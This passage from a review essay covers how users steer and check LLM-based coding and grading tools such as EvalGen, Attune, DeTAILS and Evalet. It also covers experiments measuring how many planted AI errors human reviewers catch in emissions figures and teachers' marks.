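Users can change some labels without editing the prompt. Muse, the tool in *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025), can have an LLM rate from 1 to 10 how relevant each excerpt is to a code, and the user sets the minimum rating at which the code applies. Raising the minimum from 6 to 7 removes the code from excerpts rated 6 and changes nothing else, so the effect is predictable even if it covers hundreds of excerpts. But if the user lowers the minimum to 4 to include one excerpt, the code also applies to every other excerpt rated 4 or more.

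### Criteria drift

Even if a tool makes every change a user asks for, the user has to know what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often work this out only while reading the model's output. They called this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also discover those criteria by grading.

They observed it in nine software practitioners who were trying EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on LLM output. Their task was to check lists of well-known people and organisations that GPT-3.5-Turbo had extracted from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as a prompt for an LLM grader, while the user marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that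 agrees best with those marks, based on the share of bad outputs it catches and the share of good ones it wrongly fails.

The participants' criteria drifted. Some people added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists they decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One of them also admitted marking outputs as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

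This makes early corrections an unreliable guide to what the user wants later. If the first ten corrections reflect a strict standard and the next ten a lenient one, a tool that learns from all 20 will match neither standard. Shankar and colleagues recommend having users reassess outputs after their criteria change, as teachers do when they revise a rubric partway through marking.

They also doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model or new data would produce different outputs. This is plausible, but participants used the tool for at most 40 minutes, so the study cannot show what happens after a week of grading.

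Grading more outputs does not help if the tool's checks use the wrong interpretation of a criterion. Participants using EvalGen wanted to keep hashtags out of the results, but one meant that "#Nike" should not produce an entry at all, while another wanted the entry "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check that looked for the "#" character. The first participant needed to reword the criterion, because every candidate check used the same wrong interpretation and grading all 100 outputs would not have improved the result.

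A separate test suggests that the choice of criteria can matter a lot. With criteria chosen by the researchers and 16 graded outputs, EvalGen caught 73% of bad product descriptions, compared with 49% for a fully automatic method, and both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On medical transcripts, the two methods performed equally well. The researchers also graded the outputs, so the test does not show how well a user whose criteria were still changing would do.

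### How Attune gets from comparisons to scores

Attune is designed for users whose criteria are still forming, so it doesn't require a rubric at the start. The LLM only compares records two at a time and never scores them.

Comparisons have an advantage over scores because a model's ordering of items can stay stable when its scores do not. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), an LLM judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average spread of its scores for the same response rose from 0.07 points at the lowest temperature to 1.01 at the highest, but the correlation between its average scores and the intended order stayed at about 0.88. A stable order can still be wrong. In the physics study, the model ranked the essays in largely the same order from run to run, but that order had almost nothing in common with the human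 ranking.

For each pair, the LLM decides whether the first record wins, the second wins or the two tie, and lists its reasons. Comparing every pair would be expensive, so Attune samples them. It first picks enough random pairs to connect all the records, directly or through others, and then adds more until it has *n*(*n* + 1)/4 comparisons for *n* records. For 86 patients that is about 1,870 of the 3,655 possible pairs. (Chopra and colleagues describe this as 25% of pairs, which is correct only if each pair counts twice, once in each order.)

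Next, the LLM merges the reasons it gave into a list of criteria. Each criterion is either a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient is unresponsive, or a whole number. The LLM then fills in a table with the value of every criterion for every record.

The scores come from an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. It looks for the scores that contradict the fewest comparisons. Each comparison *k* has a variable *v*<sub>*k*</sub>, which is 1 if the scores contradict it and 0 otherwise, and a weight *w*<sub>*k*</sub>. The objective is to

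minimise Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*v*<sub>*k*</sub>

subject to one condition for each comparison:

- if A beats B: *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> ≥ 1 − *Mv*<sub>*k*</sub>
- if A and B tie: |*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>| ≤ *Mv*<sub>*k*</sub>

Here *s*<sub>A</sub> is A's score and *M* is the number of points on the scale, so *M* is 3 on a scale of 1 to 3. If *v*<sub>*k*</sub> is 0, the first condition requires A to score at least one point more than B. If *v*<sub>*k*</sub> is 1, it requires only that A score no more than two points below B, which is always true on this scale. The program can therefore ignore any comparison, but doing so adds that comparison's weight as a penalty.

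The weight is 1 for a win and 2 for a tie. Chopra and colleagues reason that a tie counts as two claims, that A is not better than B and that B is not better than A, while a win counts as only one.

The program must be able to ignore some comparisons because an LLM may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores satisfies all three. Lowering the temperature does not prevent this. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), two Qwen models violated a consistent order about as often at a temperature of 0.1 as at 0.9, and roughly three times as often on hard material as on easy material.

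Attune writes rules that describe each group of records with the same score. It looks for conditions that are common inside the group and rare outside it. For example, if 60% of the patients who score 3 have respiratory distress and 10% of the others do, the ratio is 6, which makes respiratory distress a strong candidate for the rule. The rules summarise scores that the program has already assigned, and a rule affects scoring only if the user turns it into a constraint.

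### What one correction changes

The program treats a user's correction as a hard constraint, which it must always satisfy. Suppose a teacher is scoring four essays from 1 to 3, and the LLM has made five comparisons. A beats B, C and D; B beats C; and C ties with D. The only scores that satisfy all five comparisons are 3 for A, 2 for B, and 1 for both C and D.

The teacher thinks C is excellent and drags it to 3. Nothing can now score higher than C, so the program has to contradict both "A beats C" and "B beats C", for a penalty of 2. It still has to choose a score for D.

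| D's score | Tie between C and D | "A beats D" | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Kept | Contradicted, costs 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 2 | Contradicted, costs 2 | Kept | 4 |

D therefore rises to 3 as well, although the teacher never changed its score. This depends on the weight given to ties. If contradicting a tie added only 1 to the total, both rows would total 3, and the totals would not favor moving D.

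The scores for A and B are less constrained. Only "A beats B" still applies to them, so they could be 3 and 2, 3 and 1, or 2 and 1. All three pairs give the same objective value, so the tool could assign any of them. Correcting a different essay could therefore lower B from 2 to 1 without any evidence that B is worse. A small penalty for unnecessary changes would prevent this.

A correction in Attune spreads through recorded comparisons, not through resemblance. Suppose a fifth essay, E, is almost identical to C, but the LLM compared E only with A, and A won. After the correction, the optimal solution keeps E below A, so E scores 1 or 2 while C gets 3. In the triage walkthrough, when the clinician dragged one patient with respiratory distress, two others with the same problem moved up, but a third could have stayed where they were.

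Ties matter most here because they pull similar records to the same score, and their frequency varies by model. When Chopra and colleagues gave four models the same pairs, 5% of Gemma 2's comparisons were ties, compared with 23% of Claude Opus 4.7's. The same drag could therefore move different records depending on which model made the comparisons.

### What else the user can change

Chopra and colleagues list six actions. The user can take some directly on the screen and others only by typing a request into the chat.

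| Action | What the user does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Set an example | Fixes one record at a score | Hard constraint on that record |
| Set bounds | Limits a record to a range of scores | Hard constraint on that record |
| Edit a rule | Gives a score to every record that matches a rule | Hard constraint on each matching record |
| Set a distribution | Chooses how many records should get each score | Soft constraint: the program pays for each record above or below a target |
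| Add a criterion | Names and defines a new feature | Adds a column to the table of criteria |
| Remove a criterion | Drops a feature | Deletes its column and the comparisons whose reasons mention it |

Hard constraints build up over a session, so a new correction does not undo an old one, whereas rewriting a prompt can. But a constraint from the first ten minutes still applies after the user's criteria have drifted. If two constraints conflict, such as a rule that gives a patient a score of 4 and an example that gives the same patient a 2, the program would have no solution.

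Editing a rule avoids the problem of the fifth essay because the edit applies to every matching record, whether or not the LLM ever compared them. But the LLM decides which records match when it fills in the table of criteria. If it wrongly recorded an unresponsive patient as responsive, a rule that gives unresponsive patients a 4 will miss that patient.

Adding a criterion doesn't change any scores by itself, which users may not expect. The program assigns scores using only the comparisons and the user's constraints. A clinician who adds "Age" gets a new column, but the scores stay the same until they write a rule about it.

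Removing a criterion can change scores immediately. If a user removes "Bleeding" because the model seems to give it too much weight, Attune deletes the comparisons whose stated reasons mention bleeding. The LLM's stated reasons may not be the real ones, so Attune can delete comparisons that the LLM would have decided the same way without bleeding, and keep comparisons where bleeding influenced the result but the LLM gave another reason. A record could also lose all its comparisons, and then any score would fit it equally well.

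A target distribution is a looser constraint, and fixed scores take precedence over it. If the user wants 10 patients at the highest score and the program assigns 12, the excess adds 2 to the total penalty. Moving one patient from an overfull group to one that is short lowers the penalty by 2, so the move on its own is worthwhile only if the comparisons it contradicts add less than 2.

Users can also describe a change in the chat. The LLM translates the message into these actions instead of rewriting a prompt, and the user approves the plan before it runs. When the clinician in the walkthrough asks that only unresponsive patients get the highest score, the LLM plans two steps, giving unresponsive patients a 4 and limiting everyone else to scores from 1 to 3. The LLM can still misread the request, but the clinician has a chance to notice before any scores change.

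### Attune against prompt optimisation

Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with GEPA, in which an LLM studies wrongly scored records and proposes a better prompt. Both received the same kinds of feedback on three sets of records: 86 simulated patients scored from 1 to 4, 500 student essays about the effects of computers scored from 1 to 6, and 500 products scored from 0 to 2 for how well they matched the search "upholstered bed". The table shows the share of scores that exactly matched the experts'.

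| Feedback | Triage: prompt | Triage: Attune | Essays: prompt | Essays: Attune | Products: prompt | Products: Attune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| One example per score | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| True distribution | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Scoring rules | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Attune was ahead in all 12 comparisons, but it didn't always gain more from feedback than the prompt did. On triage, it led by 24 points before it received any feedback, because it compared patients instead of scoring them one by one. Rules then raised the prompt's accuracy by 42 points and Attune's by 26, which cut the lead to 8 points, or about seven patients. On essays and products, Attune gained more than the prompt from each kind of feedback.

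The essay scores are less impressive than the lead suggests. About 52% of the essays had a reference score of 4, so giving every essay a 4 would have beaten all four prompt results and two of Attune's. Attune's low accuracy without feedback comes partly from its objective, which is to contradict as few of the LLM's comparisons as possible. Even if the LLM ranked all 500 essays perfectly and never declared a tie, the program would best meet this objective by making the six groups equal in size. Only about 41% of the scores would then be right, because the experts' scores cluster at 4 and 5. This helps explain why a target distribution raised accuracy on essays from 0.18 to 0.61 but did not help on triage, where the experts' scores were more evenly spread.

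Chopra and colleagues simulated the feedback from the experts' answers, so every example and target distribution was correct. A real user sometimes pins a record to the wrong score. Attune would enforce that score and might pull other records towards it, but the comparison does not measure how much harm this would do. The correct examples may also have inflated the results slightly, because they fixed the scores of four of the 86 patients at the right answer. If these four count towards accuracy, they could account for much of the 3-point gain from examples on triage.

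For the test of rules, the researchers translated each dataset's scoring guide by hand into the criteria that Attune had found, and only Attune received this help. In the triage guide, for instance, a 4 means that the patient is unlikely to survive, which calls for a medical prediction. The rule they gave Attune was "Score 4 if unresponsive", which anyone can check against the notes. The prompt kept the guide's original wording and added some general advice. Some of Attune's advantage with rules may therefore come from this translation, which users would have to do themselves.

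All of these results come from GPT-4.1. In the separate test with four models, kappa between models averaged 0.36 for exact scores and 0.57 with partial credit for near misses. Agreement was lowest on essays, with a kappa of 0.18 for exact scores. A user who switched models would probably see many scores change, but not the ones they had fixed by hand.

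## What users did when they tried these tools

In the test comparing Attune with prompt optimisation, the simulated user always knew which scores were wrong, but real users have to find the wrong scores themselves. Several research teams have watched people try to do this, mostly in sessions of an hour or two with fewer than 20 participants.

### Knowing where to look

Chopra and colleagues gave their early prototype to 12 people who had used LLMs as evaluators. Each session lasted 45 minutes, and participants spent 25 of them scoring records while thinking aloud. Three people worked on each of four tasks: triage, student essays, monitor stands and CVs. Participants struggled to put changes into words and could not predict what a change would do.

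Participants' strategies depended on whether they had expert scores to compare with the model's. They had these for triage and essays, where one participant went straight to the mismatches and another started with the largest gaps. The monitor stands and CVs had no expert scores, and participants found it hard to judge their progress. One didn't know how to track the scores of CVs they had already read closely. The participants with an efficient strategy were the ones who could use expert scores to find the model's errors, and an analyst working with new comments doesn't have those scores.

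Without an answer key, people may let the model's scores decide what they read. *Evalet* (2025) describes a tool of the same name for checking an LLM that grades other LLMs' writing. Ten people who had worked on LLM projects each spent two hours reviewing grades for short horror stories and advertisements. Seven used the scores to choose which texts to open, often picking those at 0% or 100%. In a version that gave one overall justification per text, one participant moved on whenever a text had scored 100% and the justification seemed sensible. Anyone who does this will miss texts that wrongly got full marks if the justification is plausible.

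The final version of Attune lets users save their own scores for some records and track how often the tool's scores match. Chopra and colleagues tried it with eight experts: an emergency surgeon, a healthcare compliance specialist, a property lawyer, three teaching assistants and two people who work on AI retrieval systems. In 60-minute sessions, each expert spent 35 to 40 minutes on a scoring task close to their field. They read records from across the score range, compared the tool's scores with their opinions and saved their own score when they disagreed. Each expert saved between three and eight scores.

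### What three to eight checked items can reveal

The surgeon found that "annotating even 4-5 patients is helpful" for comparing one re-score with the next. If a re-score changes the result for a patient the surgeon has already judged, accuracy on the annotated set changes and the surgeon can look into it. But most records are outside that set, so changes to them don't affect the accuracy figure.

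The table shows how high the tool's overall error rate could still plausibly be after a user checks a few randomly chosen items and finds them all correct. It also shows how likely those same items are to reveal the problem if a later re-score makes a random 10% of the correct scores wrong.

| Items checked | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of noticing the bad re-score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 27% |
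| 5 | 45% | 41% |
| 8 | 31% | 57% |
| 59 | 5% | Over 99% |

The middle column is the error rate *e* at which a sample of *n* items would contain no errors only one time in 20, so (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. The last column is 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. Eight correct items can rule out a very high error rate, but they cannot distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 20%.

The experts also tended to save records whose scores they disagreed with, rather than a random sample, so accuracy on their sets would start out lower than accuracy overall. If they then dragged those same records to the scores they wanted, Attune had to use those scores, and accuracy on the set would reach 100% even if every other score stayed wrong.

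Oksanen and colleagues warn LLMCode users about a similar problem, known in machine learning as overfitting. They recommend coding a separate set of texts by hand after the last change to the prompt, measuring agreement on those texts and reading the worst cases. They skipped this step in their own user study because hand coding takes a long time and they didn't want to tire the participants.

### Two readings of quick trust

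The experts accepted Attune's criteria quickly. Six of the eight thought the list was exhaustive and necessary for their task. Five added one or two criteria and five deleted between one and three, but after that they rarely returned to the list. This differs from the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues saw in sessions of similar length. Attune's criteria were drawn from the data, so the experts may have had less left to discover, or they may have stopped looking because the list seemed complete. Their standards may also have kept changing without any edits to the list, since they spent most of the remaining time adjusting rules and individual scores.

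There are good reasons for this trust. One teaching assistant clicked on the criterion "Address Negative Effects" and saw that the matching essays had scored 7, while essays on the positive effects of computers had scored 8. The assistant suspected that the LLM favoured positive essays, a pattern they could not have seen from any single essay. All eight experts clicked on criteria to see how the matching records were spread across the scores, and the surgeon went back to the scoring rules four times to check them against clinical guidelines. Chopra and colleagues suggest that vetting criteria and rules slows people down in a useful way and may reduce overreliance.

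But the display may also lead users to trust the scores more than they should. Some participants added a criterion of their own, saw that the tool had marked it "False" for every record, and concluded that the original list had covered everything. The same LLM fills in that column, so every record would also be marked "False" if the LLM had failed to recognise the feature. Chopra and colleagues warn that presenting criteria and rules risks "a false sense of objectivity", and they leave measuring overreliance to future work.

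The essay example fits both readings. The one-point gap may have been a bias, or the essays on positive effects may have been more persuasive, and nobody checked. Looking at groups also misses errors that don't follow a listed criterion. If the model misreads one patient out of twenty, the pattern for the group hardly changes. Chopra and colleagues did not run an experiment to test the two readings, which could be done by planting a wrong rule and comparing how many errors people find with and without the rules on screen.

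### Agreement that rises when people accept more

Sharma and colleagues had 18 qualitative researchers (six novice, six proficient and six expert) try DeTAILS. In sessions of just over two hours, each participant analysed 30 Reddit discussions from a forum they knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, proposed the codes and themes, and Sharma's team then compared these proposals with the participants' final versions.

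The match was measured with F1, which combines the share of the model's proposals that users kept with the share of the final version that came from the model. F1 averaged 0.90 for the first round of coding and 0.97 when the model applied the edited codebook to the remaining posts. For themes it was 1.00 for everyone, so by this measure none of the 18 users changed how the model had grouped the codes.

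Sharma and colleagues read these figures as strong alignment between the model and its users, but errors that users miss also count as agreement. In signal detection terms, the share of labels a user changes is *eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*, where *e* is the model's error rate, *H* is the share of errors the user corrects, and *F* is the share of correct labels the user changes. If a user changes 3% of the labels and never changes a correct one, the model may have been wrong on 3% and the user caught every error, or wrong on 30% and the user caught a tenth of them. F1 would be about the same in both cases.

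The participants' comments give some reason to doubt the first explanation. They finished their 30 discussions in about 33 minutes on average, but one expert said that for a real study they would spend "probably a week" checking the output. Another participant called the results "probably accurate" for the few posts they had reviewed. Participants did find faults, and one accepted a code but thought the quote attached to it didn't fit. Even so, they rated the tool's usefulness at 4.21 out of 5 and their workload at only 26 out of 100.

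Agreement can also rise because people change their own labels. Oksanen and colleagues ran two studies of LLMCode, in which participants coded texts by hand before seeing the model's codes. The first involved 19 design students over five hours. In the second, seven designers spent about 45 minutes coding by hand and another 45 choosing examples to bring the model's coding closer to theirs. One designer had coded a passage as "background info" but removed the code after seeing that the model had left the passage unmarked. In the next round the model coded it as "Participant Background", and the designer put the code back.

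The designer may have been correcting an oversight or been anchored by the model's output, and the agreement measures would be the same either way. Suppose a person highlights ten passages of equal length and the model highlights eight of them, for an overlap of 0.8. If the person then deletes the other two highlights, the overlap rises to 1, although the model has not improved.

Coding by hand first gave people something to compare the model with. One designer had already done the work and wasn't sure whether to adopt the model's codes. By the third round, examples the designers chose had improved the overlap more than randomly chosen ones, though the result for the meaning of the codes was less clear.

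The sessions also revealed a problem that those scores would not have shown. Several designers treated examples as replies in a chat and picked texts where the model had done something they liked. One wanted to tell the model "You've misunderstood the text", but the tool only let users show it finished examples. Oksanen and colleagues suggest letting users show the model its first attempt next to the corrected version.

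### How much people would hand over

*Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of ChatQDA, a chat assistant that runs an open-weight OpenAI model on the researcher's own computer. Four people, two of them novices, coded a five-page interview transcript by hand and then spent an hour coding it again with the assistant. They filled in a survey and gave interviews of about 40 minutes.

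The four participants rated their trust at 3.0 out of 5 on average, but with so few people, their reasons are more informative than the average. Ngo and colleagues call their attitude "conditional trust" because it varied with the step of the analysis. Participants found the assistant acceptable for pulling out excerpts, although one put its accuracy at only 50–60%. They found it less dependable for labelling the excerpts. The assistant often caught a direct statement but missed the example the speaker gave later. Changing the instructions immediately changed the results, which one participant thought could confuse a less experienced researcher.

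One participant noticed that the assistant had found eight excerpts but assigned ten codes, although it usually gave each excerpt one code. A user can spot this mismatch by counting, but has to reread the transcript to check whether the eight excerpts were the right ones. All four participants had already coded the transcript by hand, so Ngo and colleagues could have compared that coding with the assistant's, but they don't report doing so.

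In *From Assistance to Autonomy*, Kirsten, Borgert and colleagues (2025) asked researchers how much of the work they would give an AI. They interviewed 15 human-computer interaction researchers, 12 of them early in their careers, for about 45 minutes each and did not test a tool. Almost all were open to using AI under certain conditions, and one was strongly opposed.

Kirsten and colleagues sorted the participants' ideas for using AI into three levels. At the lowest level, AI does routine tasks such as transcription or calculating how often two coders agree. At the middle level, it suggests codes or points out passages the researcher may have missed. At the highest level, it applies a codebook while a person checks a random sample, or it codes the easy passages and refers the hard ones to a person. No participant wanted to automate a whole analysis, but some would delegate single steps, such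 as applying a finished codebook.

Most participants wanted a way to verify the AI's output. Some also worried about losing the understanding that comes from coding, which one said had "helped me immensely with the analysis". Another asked whose labels an AI should learn from when team members disagree, and one researcher recalled agreement of only 20–30% between coders.

A random sample would let these researchers estimate the error rate, which the Attune experts could not do from their saved records. But people in interviews describe what they intend to do, and a researcher with a deadline may check fewer items than planned.

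### Feeling in control

After using Attune, the eight experts rated their sense of control over the scoring decisions at 4.0 out of 5 on average. This was partly justified, because Attune's chat assistant shows a plan before it changes anything. The lawyer said this made changes "feel predictable rather than completely random". But a tool can carry out every instruction and still leave most of the wrong scores in place.

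Chopra and colleagues could have measured this for at least one task. In their separate accuracy test, Attune's scores before any steering differed from the clinicians' for about 34 of 86 patients. Two of the eight experts worked with the same triage dataset, so comparing those experts' final scores with the clinicians' would have shown how many errors they removed. Chopra and colleagues reported only the experts' ratings and actions.

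People can also feel that they have influenced a system when they haven't. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had 107 people check whether software had correctly found the faces in three rounds of 30 images. They told some participants that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, and added a 45-second pause to simulate the update. The outputs were fixed in advance, with 80% correct in every round. These participants still leaned towards agreeing that the system used their feedback correctly, with an average rating of 4.71 on a scale where 4 is neutral.

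Users also misjudged whether the system was improving. Their estimates of its accuracy fell from the first round to the third, although its accuracy didn't change. Honeycutt and colleagues had people check a simple program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Participants thought it became more accurate over time, but its accuracy didn't change either. Those who gave no feedback also thought it improved, so the impression didn't depend on believing they had corrected anything. Neither system was an LLM, but the results are a reason not to treat users' sense of progress as evidence that a system is improving.

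*Evalet* measures users' control more directly. The researchers pointed out two faults in the LLM's grading and gave participants 10 minutes to fix them by rewriting a criterion or adding examples. The researchers then tested each revised criterion on 20 new items that had the same faults. The table shows the average share of items on which the correction worked.

| Task | Ratings for each fragment of text | One overall justification per text |
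|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 77% | 73% |
| Horror stories | 25% | 38% |

Each figure comes from only five people, so the differences between the two versions may be due to chance. The gap between the tasks is much larger. In the fragment version, users could add only whole fragments as examples, even when they meant a short phrase, which probably explains some of the failures on horror stories. After a re-run, one participant checked the map of results and saw that fragments close to a new example had all taken on its rating, so the examples "seemed to be reflected". That check covers only cases near the example, while the researchers' test measured how often a fix carried over to new cases.

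### Whether anyone counted the errors

Users found mistakes in all of these tools, but none of the studies can give the share they found.

| Study | What the researchers counted | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Chopra and colleagues, prototype | No errors found or missed | Mismatches with the answer key, where there was one |
| Chopra and colleagues, experts | Scores each person saved | Scores they disagreed with |
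| Sharma and colleagues | Differences between the model's proposals and the final versions | Quotes that did not fit their codes |
| Oksanen and colleagues | Differences between the person's codes and the model's | Vague or overlapping codes |
| Ngo and colleagues | No errors found or missed | Ten codes for eight excerpts |
| *Evalet* | Problems with the grading that each person listed | 3.4 problems with fragment ratings, 2.3 without |

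*Evalet* comes closest to measuring a detection rate, because it compares how many problems the same people found with two designs. But nobody knew the total number of wrong judgements, so the 3.4 problems found could be most of them or a small fraction.

These small studies are better suited to finding obstacles and strategies than to showing how common they are, because they had only four to 19 participants, often recruited through the researchers' own contacts. One designer mistaking an example for a reply is enough to show that the interface can mislead people. Watching the Attune experts revealed a way of checking groups of records that a count of corrections would have missed.

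Researchers can measure a detection rate by planting errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an LLM's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had made wrong on purpose. The experts' average agreement was 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for the correct ratings. In pairs of one planted error and one correct rating, they agreed less with the planted error 77% of the time. If signal detection theory's two bell curves are equally wide, that corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.0, less than half that of the reviewer in the earlier worked examples.

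## Experiments with known right answers: how many errors reviewers catch

Several other experiments have measured how people handle known errors in emissions figures, student marks and medical diagnoses. Most presented the answers as an AI's, though a researcher had often written them.

### Emissions figures with planted mistakes

In the largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people in the US checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. On each screen, they saw a table and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the sentence was correct. Scope 1 covers a company's own emissions, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 everything else along its value chain. Rules at the bottom of each screen explained which values counted. For example, a value had to cover the whole company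 and be in tonnes.

The researchers wrote the figures by hand, modelling the wrong ones on mistakes that LLMs had made on the same kind of table. Everyone saw the same ten tables. In the first three, the figures were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. The other seven came in random order, with four wrong figures and three correct ones, and only these counted towards the results.

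Beck and colleagues varied two other things, giving a 2×2×2 design with eight groups. Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to click "incorrect". The study also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

| Kind of error | How a reviewer can find it | Share caught |
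|---|---|---|
| Changed digits | Compare the figure with the table | 82% |
| Real value from the wrong year or scope | Check the row and column | About 77% |
| Value that doesn't count under the rules | Understand what the value measures | 31% |

Reviewers can catch the first two kinds of error just by reading carefully. In the third kind, the figure is in the table, in a plausible place, so the reviewer has to know why it is the wrong one. Most people needed more than two worked examples and a reminder of the rules on every screen to do this. Someone checking theme labels probably meets this kind of error often, for instance when a comment mentions refunds but doesn't meet the codebook's definition of a refund complaint.

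People who lack the knowledge to spot an error can also reject a right answer. For a table from BlackBerry, the AI's figure was correct, but only 21% of participants accepted it. To recognise it as correct, participants had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions from either the electricity they have contracted for or the average mix on the local grid. Beck and colleagues concede that a different report might have suited participants without this knowledge better.

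The BlackBerry table has a large effect on how skilled the reviewers appear. If the four scored errors were one of each kind, counting wrong year and wrong scope separately, participants caught about 67% of them. Overall accuracy was also about 67%, so they must have rejected the correct figures around a third of the time. Most of those rejections came from the BlackBerry table, and the rate for the other two correct figures works out at about 10%. The signal detection measure *d′* is about 0.9 with the BlackBerry table and 1.7 without it. Three correct figures are too few to give a dependable overcorrection rate.

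### Effort, money and first impressions

Participants who had to type a replacement value rejected fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. In the 2025 version of the paper, a simple comparison shows slightly higher accuracy when typing was required (68% against 66%), but a regression that adjusts for demographics, attitudes and time spent shows no difference. For this condition, the abstract of the journal version, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), reports only that people made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. The two-point gain is therefore not a good reason to require typing.

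People seem to have become more reluctant to reject figures, whatever the evidence, because rejecting them took more work. Their skill at telling right figures from wrong ones does not seem to have changed. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another supply the replacements, so that finding an error doesn't create work for the person who finds it. Their measure counted whether people rejected a wrong figure, regardless of whether the replacement they typed was right.

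The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, or people may have thought they were unlikely to be in the top 10%. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants were already trying as hard as they could. That would fit the errors they missed most, because more effort would help someone find a swapped digit but not understand Scope 2 accounting.

The total time participants spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy. In a regression that adjusted for other factors, slower participants were more accurate, but they also changed more figures that were already correct.

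The first three tables made no difference either, which is harder to explain. One group saw wrong figures in 40% of all their tables and the other in 70%, so the second group had good reason to be more suspicious. But participants were never told which figures were wrong, so anyone who missed the early errors had no reason to trust the later figures less. Participants may also have arrived with opinions about AI that three tables couldn't change.

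### People who distrust AI

Beck and colleagues had measured participants' opinions of AI a week earlier with a six-question survey, which 1,230 of them took. People with a less favourable view of AI missed fewer errors but changed more right answers, and were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than demographics did, and the pattern held after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time on the task.

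The higher accuracy depends partly on the mix of items. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, and rejecting figures readily works better when errors are common. The survey also can't show that distrust caused the difference, because the researchers didn't assign people their attitudes. This evidence gives managers little reason to try to improve checking by making staff more cynical about a model that is usually right.

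### A wrong mark with the answer key beside it

In Beck's experiment, people who accepted a wrong figure had usually missed the error or not known enough to recognise it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, removed most of the difficulty of spotting an error. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list next to it showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark by counting them.

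The suggested mark was always 5, which was wrong in both versions of the exercise. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher judged a single exercise and then gave their own mark. The researchers measured how far this mark was from the fair one, so a teacher who kept the 5 was off by 3 points.

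| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Difference in averages | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 22%. This is the regression estimate of 0.302 points divided by the average gap of 1.386 points under the colleague label. The regression adjusts for characteristics such as subject, county, age and education. Without this adjustment, the average gaps differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The regression estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.50 points, so the effect could be quite small or much larger.

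If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the fair mark, a gap of 1.39 would mean that 46% kept a colleague's harsh mark. The AI label would add 7 percentage points by the plain averages and 10 by the regression. Teachers also gave marks in between, but the comparison suggests that most of the gap exists whoever suggested the mark. It is unclear how much of the gap is due to anchoring, because no group marked these exercises without a suggestion. Some teachers may also have had their own reasons for departing from the answer count; several commented that marks should take account of illness, learning difficulties or a student's family situation.

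The AI label made no significant difference for lenient marks, but the confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A model that combined both scenarios provides better evidence that harshness matters, because the effect of the AI label differed significantly between them.

Goulas and colleagues explain why teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague on harsh marks mainly through perceived ability, which they estimate accounts for 73% of the effect. They argue that teachers leave strict marks alone when they see the grader as competent. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, so if confidence in a grader makes teachers keep a harsh mark, they should have corrected the AI more often. The difference in ratings was smaller for harsh marks, which might explain why the AI lost less credibility there, but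 not why teachers deferred to it more than to a colleague. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so some may have rated the grader in a way that justified what they had just done.

The effect for harsh marks was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who felt confident with technology. Some of these differences are uncertain because the intervals overlap, but the age pattern resembles one in Beck's experiment, where people aged 35 and over missed fewer errors than younger adults. It may be a mistake to have a tool's most enthusiastic users check it.

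### Overriding advice that was right

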